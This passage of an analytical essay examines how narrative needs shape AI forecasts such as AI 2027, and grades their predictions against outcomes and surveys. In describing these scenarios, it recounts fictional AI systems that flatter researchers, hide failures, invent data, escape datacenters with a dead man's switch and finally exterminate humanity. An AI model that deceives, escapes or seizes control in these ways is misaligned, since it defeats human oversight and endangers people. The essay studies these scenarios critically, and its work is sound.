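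If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress should accelerate, so the multiplier would rise even without the demands of drama. But trends usually have interruptions. Max Harms, in a commentary that MIRI published as his own view, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and compares its method to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine each step going to plan. He expects trouble around Taiwan to disrupt the supply of chips. His stranger suggestions are that combining the work of ever more AI workers could take exponentially more computing power, and that groups of AI copies could start jailbreaking one another in a self-sustaining rebellion.

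The team could reply that setbacks get shorter as research speeds up. At ten times the normal speed, a year-long research problem takes about five weeks. That is a fair reply for problems that research can solve, but not for a blockade, which lasts as long as the navy enforcing it stays.

### One theft, one leak, one vote

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies inside OpenBrain pass on algorithmic secrets for years. Then thieves steal Agent-2 in a single morning, using an insider's credentials to take about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

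Harms doubts that China would steal a model so early. He thinks its leaders are fairly comfortable following close behind, and would rather collect ideas than expose their agents for one model. But he says American intelligence might instead detect China nationalising its AI companies, and Washington would then react in much the same way. If he is right, the plot would work without the theft, as long as a rival frightened the White House. Readers who find the theft far-fetched therefore have little reason to lower their estimate of a US–China race.

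The leak in October turns the safety evidence into a single event, as the theft does with espionage. Until then, the evidence against Agent-4 consists of scattered odd test results, which researchers assemble into a memo. Once the memo is in the *New York Times*, the whole country is arguing about the same thing. Harms expects a messier reception, in which respected people call the report exaggerated and the company's press office offers a calmer reading. He distrusts any account in which a country "wakes up". He argues that even after the release of ChatGPT, most people came only to believe that AI was probably important.

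The committee has more than two options when it votes, though the story has only two endings. The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The chief executive proposes a compromise, with extra safety training and better monitoring at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee in effect gets this compromise, and it fails. In the slowdown ending, the company first locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, then gathers more evidence before shutting it down. A real company would probably go through a long series of such partial measures, any of which might work for a while.

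Nothing before the committee's vote explains its outcome. According to *AI 2027*, the committee slows down because of public pressure and its own fears, but the public is just as angry and the officials just as frightened at the start of the race ending. The scenario has a good reason for this, since it was meant to start both endings from roughly the same premises. As a result, readers learn what follows from each outcome but very little about what would change the vote.

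### Clues that lead somewhere

Gary Saul Morson, a scholar of Russian literature, distinguishes foreshadowing from sideshadowing in *Narrative and Freedom* (1994). In foreshadowing, an early event points to a later one that the author already knows about. Sideshadowing shows what else could have happened, so that what did happen looks like one possibility among several. People living through events get no foreshadowing, because the later event that would give a clue its meaning hasn't happened yet.

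The early chapters of *AI 2027* contain many small signs of dishonesty. Agent-1 flatters researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it has failed at a task. Agent-3 tells white lies, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. After September, these incidents look like a series leading to Agent-4. A real laboratory would have dozens of series like this, and its staff wouldn't know which ones mattered.

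Biological weapons follow a similar pattern. In July 2027, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini, once retrained on public data, could help amateurs design one. No attack follows, and by the end of the year people cite this as a reason to ignore other warnings. Then, in 2030, the AI uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone. There are sound technical reasons to worry about these weapons both times, but the earlier warning also prepares readers for the ending.

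The authors wrote the first draft in chronological order, one period at a time, which should have limited foreshadowing. By the second draft they had already reached an ending, so they could have arranged the early chapters to suit it, but nothing they have published suggests that they did so deliberately.

AI 2027 does provide sideshadows, mostly in notes and expandable boxes. One box concerns "neuralese", a way for AI systems to reason in long strings of numbers that humans can't read. Agent-3 reasons this way from March 2027. According to the box, the first AI systems to automate research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". The main text gives readers a choice only about a committee's decision, though whether humans can read an AI's reasoning could matter more than two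 votes on that committee.

### Two endings that answer different questions

The authors wrote the race ending first and say they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending" at the time. They chose the outcome in advance only for the hopeful ending, which they found harder to write.

This is evidence that the needs of the story didn't distort the race ending. It also means the two endings answer different questions. The race ending describes what the authors thought would happen next. For the slowdown ending, as *AI 2027* explains in a box, they asked what would most likely lead to humans keeping control.

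A slowdown can appear in most good futures and still usually fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 possible futures reach the October vote. The committee slows down in 40 of them, and 10 of those turn out well. It races in the other 60, and 2 of those turn out well. Ten of the 12 good futures involve slowing down, so a writer looking for a hopeful story should choose a slowdown. But slowing down works only a quarter of the time, and a reader who sees one slowdown succeed could conclude that slowdowns usually do.

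The two endings also have more in common than their outcomes suggest.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Who solves alignment | Agent-4, which makes Agent-5 serve its interests | Human researchers, helped by AI |
| US–China treaty | Two misaligned AI systems design it in 2029 | An aligned American system and a misaligned Chinese one design it in 2028 |
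| What enforces the treaty | Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI | Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI |
| Lost jobs | AI manages the change so well that people are happy to be replaced | The same |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills humanity and spreads into space | Humans spread into space under an American-led world government |

Anger about lost jobs helps to drive the crisis of October 2027. As the row on jobs shows, both endings resolve that anger within about a year, in almost the same words. Once a story contains a superintelligence, its writer can settle any subplot by having the AI solve the problem. Neither ending leaves the world in an intermediate state, such as a slowdown that lasts two years and then collapses, or a company that keeps catching and retraining deceptive systems without ever being sure it has succeeded.

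The slowdown ending leaves open whether the small committee that controls the superintelligence will give up this power or keep it indefinitely. The authors think either could happen, and they sketch both without choosing. This is good forecasting practice, but the passage comes just after humans have begun settling the solar system, when many readers will already have decided that the story ended happily.

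### The miracles objection

Harms considers the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario. He writes that the slowdown "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. He thinks leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight and wouldn't see the need to build a fundamentally different kind of mind. He also expects that a country that rolled back its AI would soon fall behind, and that enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere if both countries paused. The 2028 election also seems too calm to him.

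Harms's most damaging objection is to Agent-4's behavior in the slowdown ending, where researchers question isolated copies of it, catch them contradicting one another, and shut it down. He thinks Agent-4 would have foreseen this, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*. It would have escaped from its datacenters and set up a dead man's switch. OpenBrain would also have to prepare to lock Agent-4's memory without Agent-4 noticing, even though Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity.

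The team has partly accepted this point. A note in *AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 stays because the company would eventually notice an escape, then lists reasons it might leave anyway. In reply to a similar objection online, the team suggested that Agent-4 could be much better at research than at office politics, but conceded that the objection might just make the slowdown ending less likely. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) returns to the same moment, but gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each only a month behind, and changes what happens after the company discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned.

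The technical part of the slowdown is quick too. The committee votes in October 2027, and by January 2028 the company has Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning humans can read. "AI 2027" says that this ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and needs luck, and doesn't recommend it as a plan. Harms agrees that the ending is too hopeful but disagrees about how much. He has written a hopeful scenario himself and doesn't object to others doing so, as long as they label it clearly.

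The race ending also contains some convenient successes. Agent-4 has to work out how to make a more capable successor serve its interests, which no human has managed, and it does so in about a month. The American and Chinese systems then have to agree on a joint successor that neither can cheat. Harms doesn't call these miracles, and one reason to treat them more leniently is that a failed step in the race ending may only lead to a different bad outcome, while a failed step in the slowdown ending usually destroys the good one. If Agent-4 failed to control Agent-5, for example, humans would still face an AI with the wrong goals.

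Harms asks the team to publish statistics on how its tabletop exercises ended. If humans kept control in, say, one game in ten, readers would know better how to weigh the two endings the website presents side by side. The statistics wouldn't give the true odds, since the players were guessing too.

### What an ending explains

Frank Kermode, an English critic, argued in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967) that people live in the middle of events and imagine endings to make sense of the middle. For example, we hear a clock go "tick-tock", although the two sounds are the same, because calling the second one "tock" gives the interval a beginning and an end. Kermode also distinguished fictions, which people use while remembering that they are made up, from myths, which people have come to accept as true.

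The endings of *AI 2027* serve as the "tock" that gives earlier events their meaning. A reader who stopped at September would see a company with a very capable system and some worrying test results, much of which might come to nothing. A reader who continued to the race ending would see the same month as one of the last chances to prevent extinction. Looking at the present this way can be useful, as long as the reader remembers that September got this meaning from invented events in 2030.

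The philosopher J. David Velleman argues in *Narrative Explanation* (2003) that a story can make its audience feel they understand what happened, even without a causal explanation, because their emotions have run a familiar course, such as fear giving way to grief or relief. He uses an example from Aristotle in which a man murders Mitys, and a statue of Mitys later falls and kills the murderer. The story feels complete even though the murder didn't cause the statue to fall.

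In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leaders vote to ignore a warning, everyone grows rich, and then the AI adviser they trust turns on them. In the last sentence, the civilisation that began on Earth has a glorious future, "but not with us". The ending feels like a punishment for the vote. The argument that this would happen depends on much earlier claims that training gives Agent-4 the wrong goals and that humans can't correct them. The ending may shake readers, but it gives them no more reason to believe those claims.

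Readers' relief can hide a gap in the explanation just as well. The slowdown ending explains in a few sentences why Safer-2 is aligned. Researchers try many training methods, read the model's reasoning to see what each one produced, and find one that rewards the right goals. Unlike the falling statue, this is a real cause, but the explanation is brief for the hardest problem in the story. Readers who have just watched humanity come close to disaster may be too relieved to want a longer one.

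### Stopping early, or moving the ending

Kokotajlo's 2021 post, *What 2026 looks like*, shows that a dated narrative doesn't need a resolution. It stops at 2026 with nothing settled, so it needs no decisive vote, and its events don't have to build toward a catastrophe or a rescue. But the years he never wrote up were the ones that mattered most, and a reader who took the quiet ending as a prediction that things would stay quiet would have misunderstood him.

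*AI 2040* ends with AI systems and human governments planning humanity's future among the stars after superintelligence arrives. The team moved this part of the ending out of the main text and into an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the team worried policymakers in Washington would be put off by discussions of what kind of auction should decide who gets which galaxies.

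The move didn't change any forecast, and anyone can read the epilogue, but it does affect how the plan looks. A policymaker can judge datacenter inspections without a view on galaxies, but somebody asked to support giving AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons might reasonably want to know what the planners expect to come next. Alexander also mentions that somebody warned him against the term "UBI" (universal basic income), and that the plan calls its payments a "citizen's dividend". The same team has now written for general readers, who want to know how the story ends, and for officials, who may stop reading if it ends too strangely, and it put the far future in a different place each time.

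### Did the rewrite make too much of China?

SE Gyges, the critic who accused Kokotajlo of keeping OpenAI's assumptions, also objects to how much space the arms race gets. Gyges argues that the thriller material about China overshadows the message about safety, possibly because one author rewrote the text to be more entertaining.

Alexander probably didn't introduce the Chinese threat, though he may well have made it more exciting to read about. By the team's account, the events were in place before he restyled them, and the tabletop exercises already started from the theft. The team also published a separate security forecast to justify predicting it.

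Gyges also calls the arms race the main conflict for most of the text, which is partly right. Excluding notes and boxes, China or its AI company appears in nine of the 15 dated chapters before the endings, but only two of those chapters are mainly about China. Elsewhere, China is mainly the reason given for not slowing down, so it matters more to the argument than its share of the text suggests.

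The plot gives a mixed message about the race. In the race ending, America stays ahead of China and everyone dies anyway, which is a clear warning against racing. In the slowdown ending, however, the American AI is aligned, the Chinese AI isn't and betrays its government, and the world ends up under obvious American control. Gyges points out that no version has China aligning its AI while America fails. As a result, readers who want AI to be safe and readers who want America to win can favor the same ending. Human diplomats don't reach a lasting agreement by themselves in either version.

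Vice President Vance's reaction fits either reading. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Gyges takes this as proof that the warning failed. Another reader replied that officials had seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was an achievement that Vance didn't dismiss a pause outright. His answer doesn't show what he would have said if he hadn't read the scenario.

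### Sable's convenient breakthrough

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a new technique that lets an AI called Sable think better when it runs on more chips at once. The company that trains Sable runs it on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems, and during that run Sable begins to plan against its makers.

In his 2025 review of the book, Alexander objects that the technique, though not especially implausible, is a deus ex machina. He says it moves the story away from a world in which many competing systems improve gradually over years, and towards one in which a single system suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate researchers on exactly this point. Alexander argues that they should defend such a breakthrough at length if they think it is likely, and otherwise shouldn't make the story depend on it.

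Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that one of the alternative openings on their website has no breakthrough. But a gradual version would have been harder to write, because the AI would not go from safe to dangerous in a single night. People in it would also have had more chances to notice the danger and respond, so the sudden version leaves out the part of the argument that moderates would most want to examine.

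Alexander's own team solved a similar problem differently. *AI 2027* spreads its technical advances over many months, and its turning point comes from a leak and a vote. Readers can see several times when someone might have stopped Agent-4, but the team then has to explain why nobody did.

### A downward spiral without a laboratory

A feedback loop can drive escalation without a rogue AI or a secret project. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. In the story, AI works well, so companies replace office workers with it. Those workers spend less, which hurts other companies, and they also cut staff and put the savings into more AI. The losses then spread to lenders and the housing market. Each round of cuts causes the next, so the crisis grows without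 anyone stealing a model or casting a deciding vote.

Whether such a spiral keeps growing depends on a number that the plot doesn't supply. Suppose that an initial $100 billion fall in spending leads to further cuts that reduce spending by a fraction *k* of that amount, and that each later round shrinks by the same fraction. If *k* is less than 1, the total fall is:

total fall = $100 billion ÷ (1 − *k*)

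With *k* at 0.5 the total is $200 billion, and with *k* at 0.9 it is $1 trillion. Both totals are painful but finite. The spiral continues without limit only if *k* is 1 or more, so that each round is at least as large as the one before.

Economists who criticised the piece named several forces that would keep this number down. Cheaper production lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same income. Owners spend or invest the money that companies save. Central banks can cut interest rates, and governments can cut taxes or send people money. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, added that if companies rush to replace workers, the price of computing power should rise until some of those workers are cheaper than the AI.

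Citrini defends its piece at the start by saying that it describes a scenario and is not a prediction. The aim was to get investors to consider a risk that few people had examined. The scenario also includes a government response, in which politicians propose payments to displaced workers and new ways of sharing the gains from AI, but argue for too long while the damage spreads. The piece closes by reminding readers that it is still February 2026 and that there is time to prepare.

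That defence answers the complaint that Citrini claimed to know the future, but not the economists' main complaint, because even a "what if" story implies that each step would follow from the one before. Slow politics could explain why help from Congress comes late, but it wouldn't stop prices from falling or the owners of AI companies from spending their profits. To show that the spiral could keep growing, Citrini would need to estimate how much these forces would offset it in each round.

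## Comparing the stories with what happened

Citrini's spiral could still come true by June 2028. Many of the dates in other narratives have already arrived, including nearly all of those in *What 2026 looks like* and those in the 2025 and 2026 chapters of *AI 2027*. If the needs of storytelling distort forecasts, the mistakes in these works should show a pattern.

### The pattern to look for

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on one American company being clearly in front, a Chinese rival being close behind, and AI speeding up AI research. A different test score in mid-2025 would barely change the story. If the writers stretched their forecasts to suit the plot, the claims it depends on should be wrong more often than the background claims, and wrong in the direction that helps the plot. For example, the real leader might have a shorter lead than OpenBrain has in the scenario. A longer lead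 would also be an error, but the needs of the plot wouldn't explain it.

The comparison with background claims matters because authors who expect fast progress will date most developments too early, whether or not the plot needs them. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which involved no storytelling, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later.

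A wrong prediction also doesn't prove that anyone distorted a claim. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a LessWrong post, Lifland explains that the team thought a few big algorithmic advances would probably arrive before the superhuman coder, so it picked the likeliest ones, neuralese and a memory bank shared by copies of the AI. Each might have had less than a 50% chance of arriving that soon. A writer who includes ten details and honestly gives each a 40% chance of coming true should expect six to be wrong on average.

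### A scenario with almost no plot

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user picked out 35 statements about 2022–2024 from Kokotajlo's nearly plotless 2021 scenario that could count as predictions. The user scored them from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, mostly by intuition and in about an hour. The table corrects an addition error in the post's totals.

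| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Getting 54% completely right is impressive for a forecast Kokotajlo wrote more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in 16 for 2024, as one would expect of predictions further ahead. The grader also had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than the claims about society.

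In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the whole scenario with Kokotajlo, including 2025 and 2026. Kokotajlo had foreseen the main technical steps, from chatbots to AI that writes notes to itself while reasoning, and then to agents, and he got the timing roughly right. His worst miss was political. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to become so pervasive that by 2026 liberals and conservatives would be using separate online systems. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, though he says the real effect of AI propaganda is very hard to measure.

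He made some technical mistakes too. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in coding, maths and web research instead. He also imagined assistants that play video games with their users, but hadn't worked out how expensive it would be for a model to process all those images, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring in. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 first beat *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, taking about 112,000 steps.

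In other respects the world moved faster than the scenario. Kokotajlo wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he told Collier the number was already in the billions. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while the scenario had this happening in mid-2024. An AI beat humans at Diplomacy that same year, three years ahead of the scenario.

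A propaganda war that splits the internet makes a good story, but nothing later in Kokotajlo's chronicle depends on it. He made an ordinary forecasting error. By his own account, in 2021 he saw technology companies moderating content in ways that favoured the left, assumed they would keep doing so with better tools, and expected a backlash. The error also complicates the test, because the plot-bearing claims in *AI 2027* are mostly about companies, governments and the public, while many of its background claims are about test scores and sums of money. If the plot-bearing claims prove less accurate, that may simply be because politics is harder to predict.

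Graders sometimes disagree about what counts as a hit. The scenario predicted "nothing substantially bigger" in 2024, meaning no much larger models. The LessWrong grader listed this among its most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. There is also a selection effect. Other people wrote futures for the 2021 workshop, but graders focus on Kokotajlo's, partly because it did so well.

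### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It converted each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means that the real figure moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

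The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged its predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions are about computing power, so the team grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To its credit, the team chose the less flattering method, because it thinks capability is a more direct sign of progress than computing power.

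In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. But the team had also changed what it was measuring, so nobody can tell from the two headline figures how much of the rise came from faster progress. It dropped the mid-2025 test scores, one of which had been far from the prediction, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. It also began to score AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models.

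The score for AI's effect on research speed is especially hard to interpret. After *AI 2027* came out, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project team concluded that it had started the story from too high a figure. In a reply to a reader, it said its estimate for late 2025 was now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. A team member told the blog Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from this change in the starting level and much less from slow growth since then.

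Whether the team's forecast for coding tasks was right depends on which of two versions is used. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a skilled human would need. This length has grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's April 2025 model that matches the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph that the team originally shared, which contained an error.

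A bigger problem for detecting the effects of storytelling is that a pace measures differences from the story only as differences in speed. AI could progress at three-quarters of the story's speed without any company becoming as dominant as the story's OpenBrain. The February assessment puts the leading American company 0–2 months ahead of its rivals, compared with 3–9 months in the story. That is a serious miss for a plot about one dominant company, but the assessment includes it only in the qualitative comments, so it doesn't affect the 65%.

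The qualitative predictions also include some that could hardly have failed. The team says its description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when it published the scenario. Other predictions are too vague to grade with confidence. *AI 2027* says that companies "frequently" update their models. One reader took this to mean daily or weekly retraining, while the team counts a faster series of releases as fulfilling the prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says that nobody can confirm that a model is aligned, so the claim can be graded only when something goes wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are more useful even when they are individually unlikely.

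One of the calmer predictions in *AI 2027* may have understated what happened. *AI 2027* predicted that late 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A note limits the prediction to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and the team isn't sure whether the Grok case counts because users had prompted some of it.

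Outsiders face the same choices about how to grade. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems, and *AI 2027* predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The *AI 2027* team gives the best actual score as 74.5% and calls progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* used scores that allow a model many attempts at once, found a score of 82% at the end of September, and called the prediction remarkably close. It concluded overall that the mid-2025 predictions came true weeks late. Commenters pointed out that the scenario was published only about four months before its August target, so even a one-month delay means progress was 20–25% slower than predicted.

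These early predictions weren't very bold. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, thinks *AI 2027* reflects the default expectations of well-informed people who follow AI, and wonders whether the same was true of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubts that even a committed sceptic's predictions for mid-2025 would have been much less accurate. A sceptic would probably also have expected better agents and bigger datacenters.

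### Twelve claims

The table compares twelve claims from *AI 2027* with their outcomes. Reasonable people could disagree about which of them are plot-bearing.

| Claim | Role | Outcome | Source for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: AI scores 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use | Background | 62% in late September and 70% in early October, on a revised version of the test | *Checking in on AI-2027* |
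| Mid-2025: AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Background | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| June 2025: the leading company is worth $500 billion | Background | OpenAI had reached this value by October 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| End of 2025: the leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | Background | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| Late 2025: American rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | Plot-bearing | 0–2 months | AI Futures Project |
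| Early 2026: AI makes the leader's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Plot-bearing | Behind the story, on rough estimates | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are about six months behind | Plot-bearing | Roughly right; about four months on Epoch's index, which may understate the gap | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Mid-2026: China begins to centralise its AI research | Plot-bearing | No sign of it by August | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
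| Mid-2026: the leader can protect itself against insiders and top criminal hackers | Background | Not achieved by August | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| 2026: the leader earns $35 billion over the year | Background | Open until the year ends | |
| Late 2026: the stock market has risen 30% during the year | Background | Open until the year ends | |
| Late 2026: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Background | Open until the year ends | |

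The two revenue claims use different measures. Annualised revenue takes recent sales and scales them up to a full year, so at a fast-growing company it runs well ahead of the revenue for the calendar year. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. If it grew at a steady percentage rate from $18 billion at the start of the year to $55 billion at the end, the company would earn:

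(55 − 18) ÷ ln(55 ÷ 18) ≈ $33 billion

This is close to the story's $35 billion. On this path, the company would pass $50 billion in annualised revenue in November. The fair comparison for that figure is with the story's annualised figures, since comparing it with the $35 billion would wrongly suggest that the company was far ahead of the story. The team member who replied to Second Thoughts said that revenue was ahead of the story's annualised figures and that valuation, which had been behind in February, was now about on track.

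The stock market claim looks less likely to come true than it might have in the summer. In *AI #196* (2026), one of his weekly reviews of AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a sharp fall in November. If the market does finish 30% up, the claim will be correct, but it is a background claim, since no later event in the story depends on share prices.

The 50% speed-up is the hardest of the settled claims to check, because it covers all of a company's algorithmic progress, including the time it takes to run experiments, while most of the evidence is about programming. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own coding speed-up at 4 times on average. A newer METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate for coding is 2 times. Even if he is right, the effect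 on research as a whole would be smaller, because faster programmers still have to wait for computing power.

### What the misses can show

Outcomes are known for nine of the twelve claims. Of the four that the plot depends on, three were wrong in the direction the plot needs. The leader's advantage is smaller than the story predicted, AI has sped up research less, and China hasn't centralised. Among the five background claims, the two test scores and the valuation were also reached later than predicted, while revenue exceeded the prediction. The security claim was wrong too, but the plot hardly needed that error, since the claim's failure makes an AI model easier to steal.

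Three of the four plot-bearing claims missed, as did three of the five background claims. If storytelling made no difference and the six misses fell at random among the nine claims, at least three would land on plot-bearing claims about 60% of the time. If OSWorld counts as a hit, because AI reached the predicted score only weeks late, the figure is 36%. Either result could easily be due to chance.

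A much larger sample would help. If the true miss rates were 75% for plot-bearing claims and 60% for background claims, a grader would need about 150 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The claims would also have to be independent. Many of those in *AI 2027* depend on how fast AI improves overall, so one wrong guess about that can produce many misses.

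Public concern about AI may be another plot-bearing claim, because the story needs public anger to help bring about the committee. The team calls this its biggest predictive error, since the survey it chose as a measure has shown no progress. It wonders whether it should have chosen a different measure, as AI does seem more prominent than a year ago. The team may be right, but looking for a new measure after seeing the result is risky. Counting public concern as a fifth plot-bearing claim and a fourth miss would lower the 60% figure only to 50%.

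The sample therefore can't separate the effects of storytelling from ordinary forecasting errors. The worst misses concern the leader's advantage, the Chinese government and the public, the subjects a writer would be most tempted to simplify. The team also studied these subjects less than technology, and Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were worse on society than on technology even though he wasn't writing a plot then. An argument can depend on a wrong forecast as much as a plot can. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) identifies Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source models would fade as the clearest miss in his essay, and that expectation matters to his case about competition between countries.

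The results count against the idea that the writers exaggerated everything for effect. A story that did so would probably not have underestimated revenue or estimated China's distance from the frontier this accurately. The results also suggest that readers should do more than push the dates back. Someone who moves the events of *AI 2027* a year or two later, but still assumes a dominant American company and a single Chinese project, is keeping two of the more doubtful claims.

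The predictions that matter most to the plot are for 2027, starting with the theft in February and the superhuman coder in March. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, a sceptic of the scenario, finds most of it unsurprising until Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers a shorter period than his 2021 scenario but contains more technological change, which should make it harder to get right. The AI Futures Project titled its 10 November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but thinks AI that can fully automate AI research has somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027.

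## Whether surveys, probability questions, models and essays avoid the distortions

The worst misses in *AI 2027* concerned one company's lead, the Chinese government and the public, and a forecaster who wasn't writing a story could have left out all three. Surveys, probability questions, quantitative models and essays let people forecast AI without inventing a company like OpenBrain or an AI like Agent-4. But these formats have their own requirements, which can also change a forecast, sometimes by more than a story would. Survey questions have to be short, probability questions need answers that somebody can check, models need quantities, and essays need a thesis.

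### Surveys and the wording of questions

Katja Grace, who helped organise the 2021 vignettes workshop, also runs AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Respondents don't have to settle on a single year, and the result includes the late dates that a story leaves out.

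A survey also lets people report several worries at once, while a plot usually needs one main threat. Researchers answered the newest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio.hu, 2026), 83% saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, and about 70% said the same of authoritarian control and growing inequality. Only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*.

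The dates, however, depend heavily on the wording of the question. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others forecast when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The table shows the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50%.

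| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the occupations question, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further off. Only the tasks question includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite being told not to. Specialists can make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out.

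Taken literally, the two dates imply a very odd future. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect several generations to pass between AI that does everything better than people and AI that can do every job. He suspects that they didn't think about it very hard. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different groups, so no respondent had to face the contradiction. A storyteller writing a history of the years from 2047 to 2116 would have had to explain why people still worked as surgeons in 2080, and would probably have noticed that one of the dates had to change.

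Even when the definition stays the same, the format of the question changes the answer. AI Impacts gives half the respondents fixed probabilities and asks for years, and does the reverse for the other half. In 2023 the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it the same chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives both formats equal weight because Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) adds that fitting curves to the answers and combining them also requires several judgement calls.

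The choice of respondents introduces a separate bias. The survey team thinks the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which respondents are drawn. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. The survey may therefore be biased towards later dates for much the same reason that stories by former laboratory staff are biased towards earlier ones.

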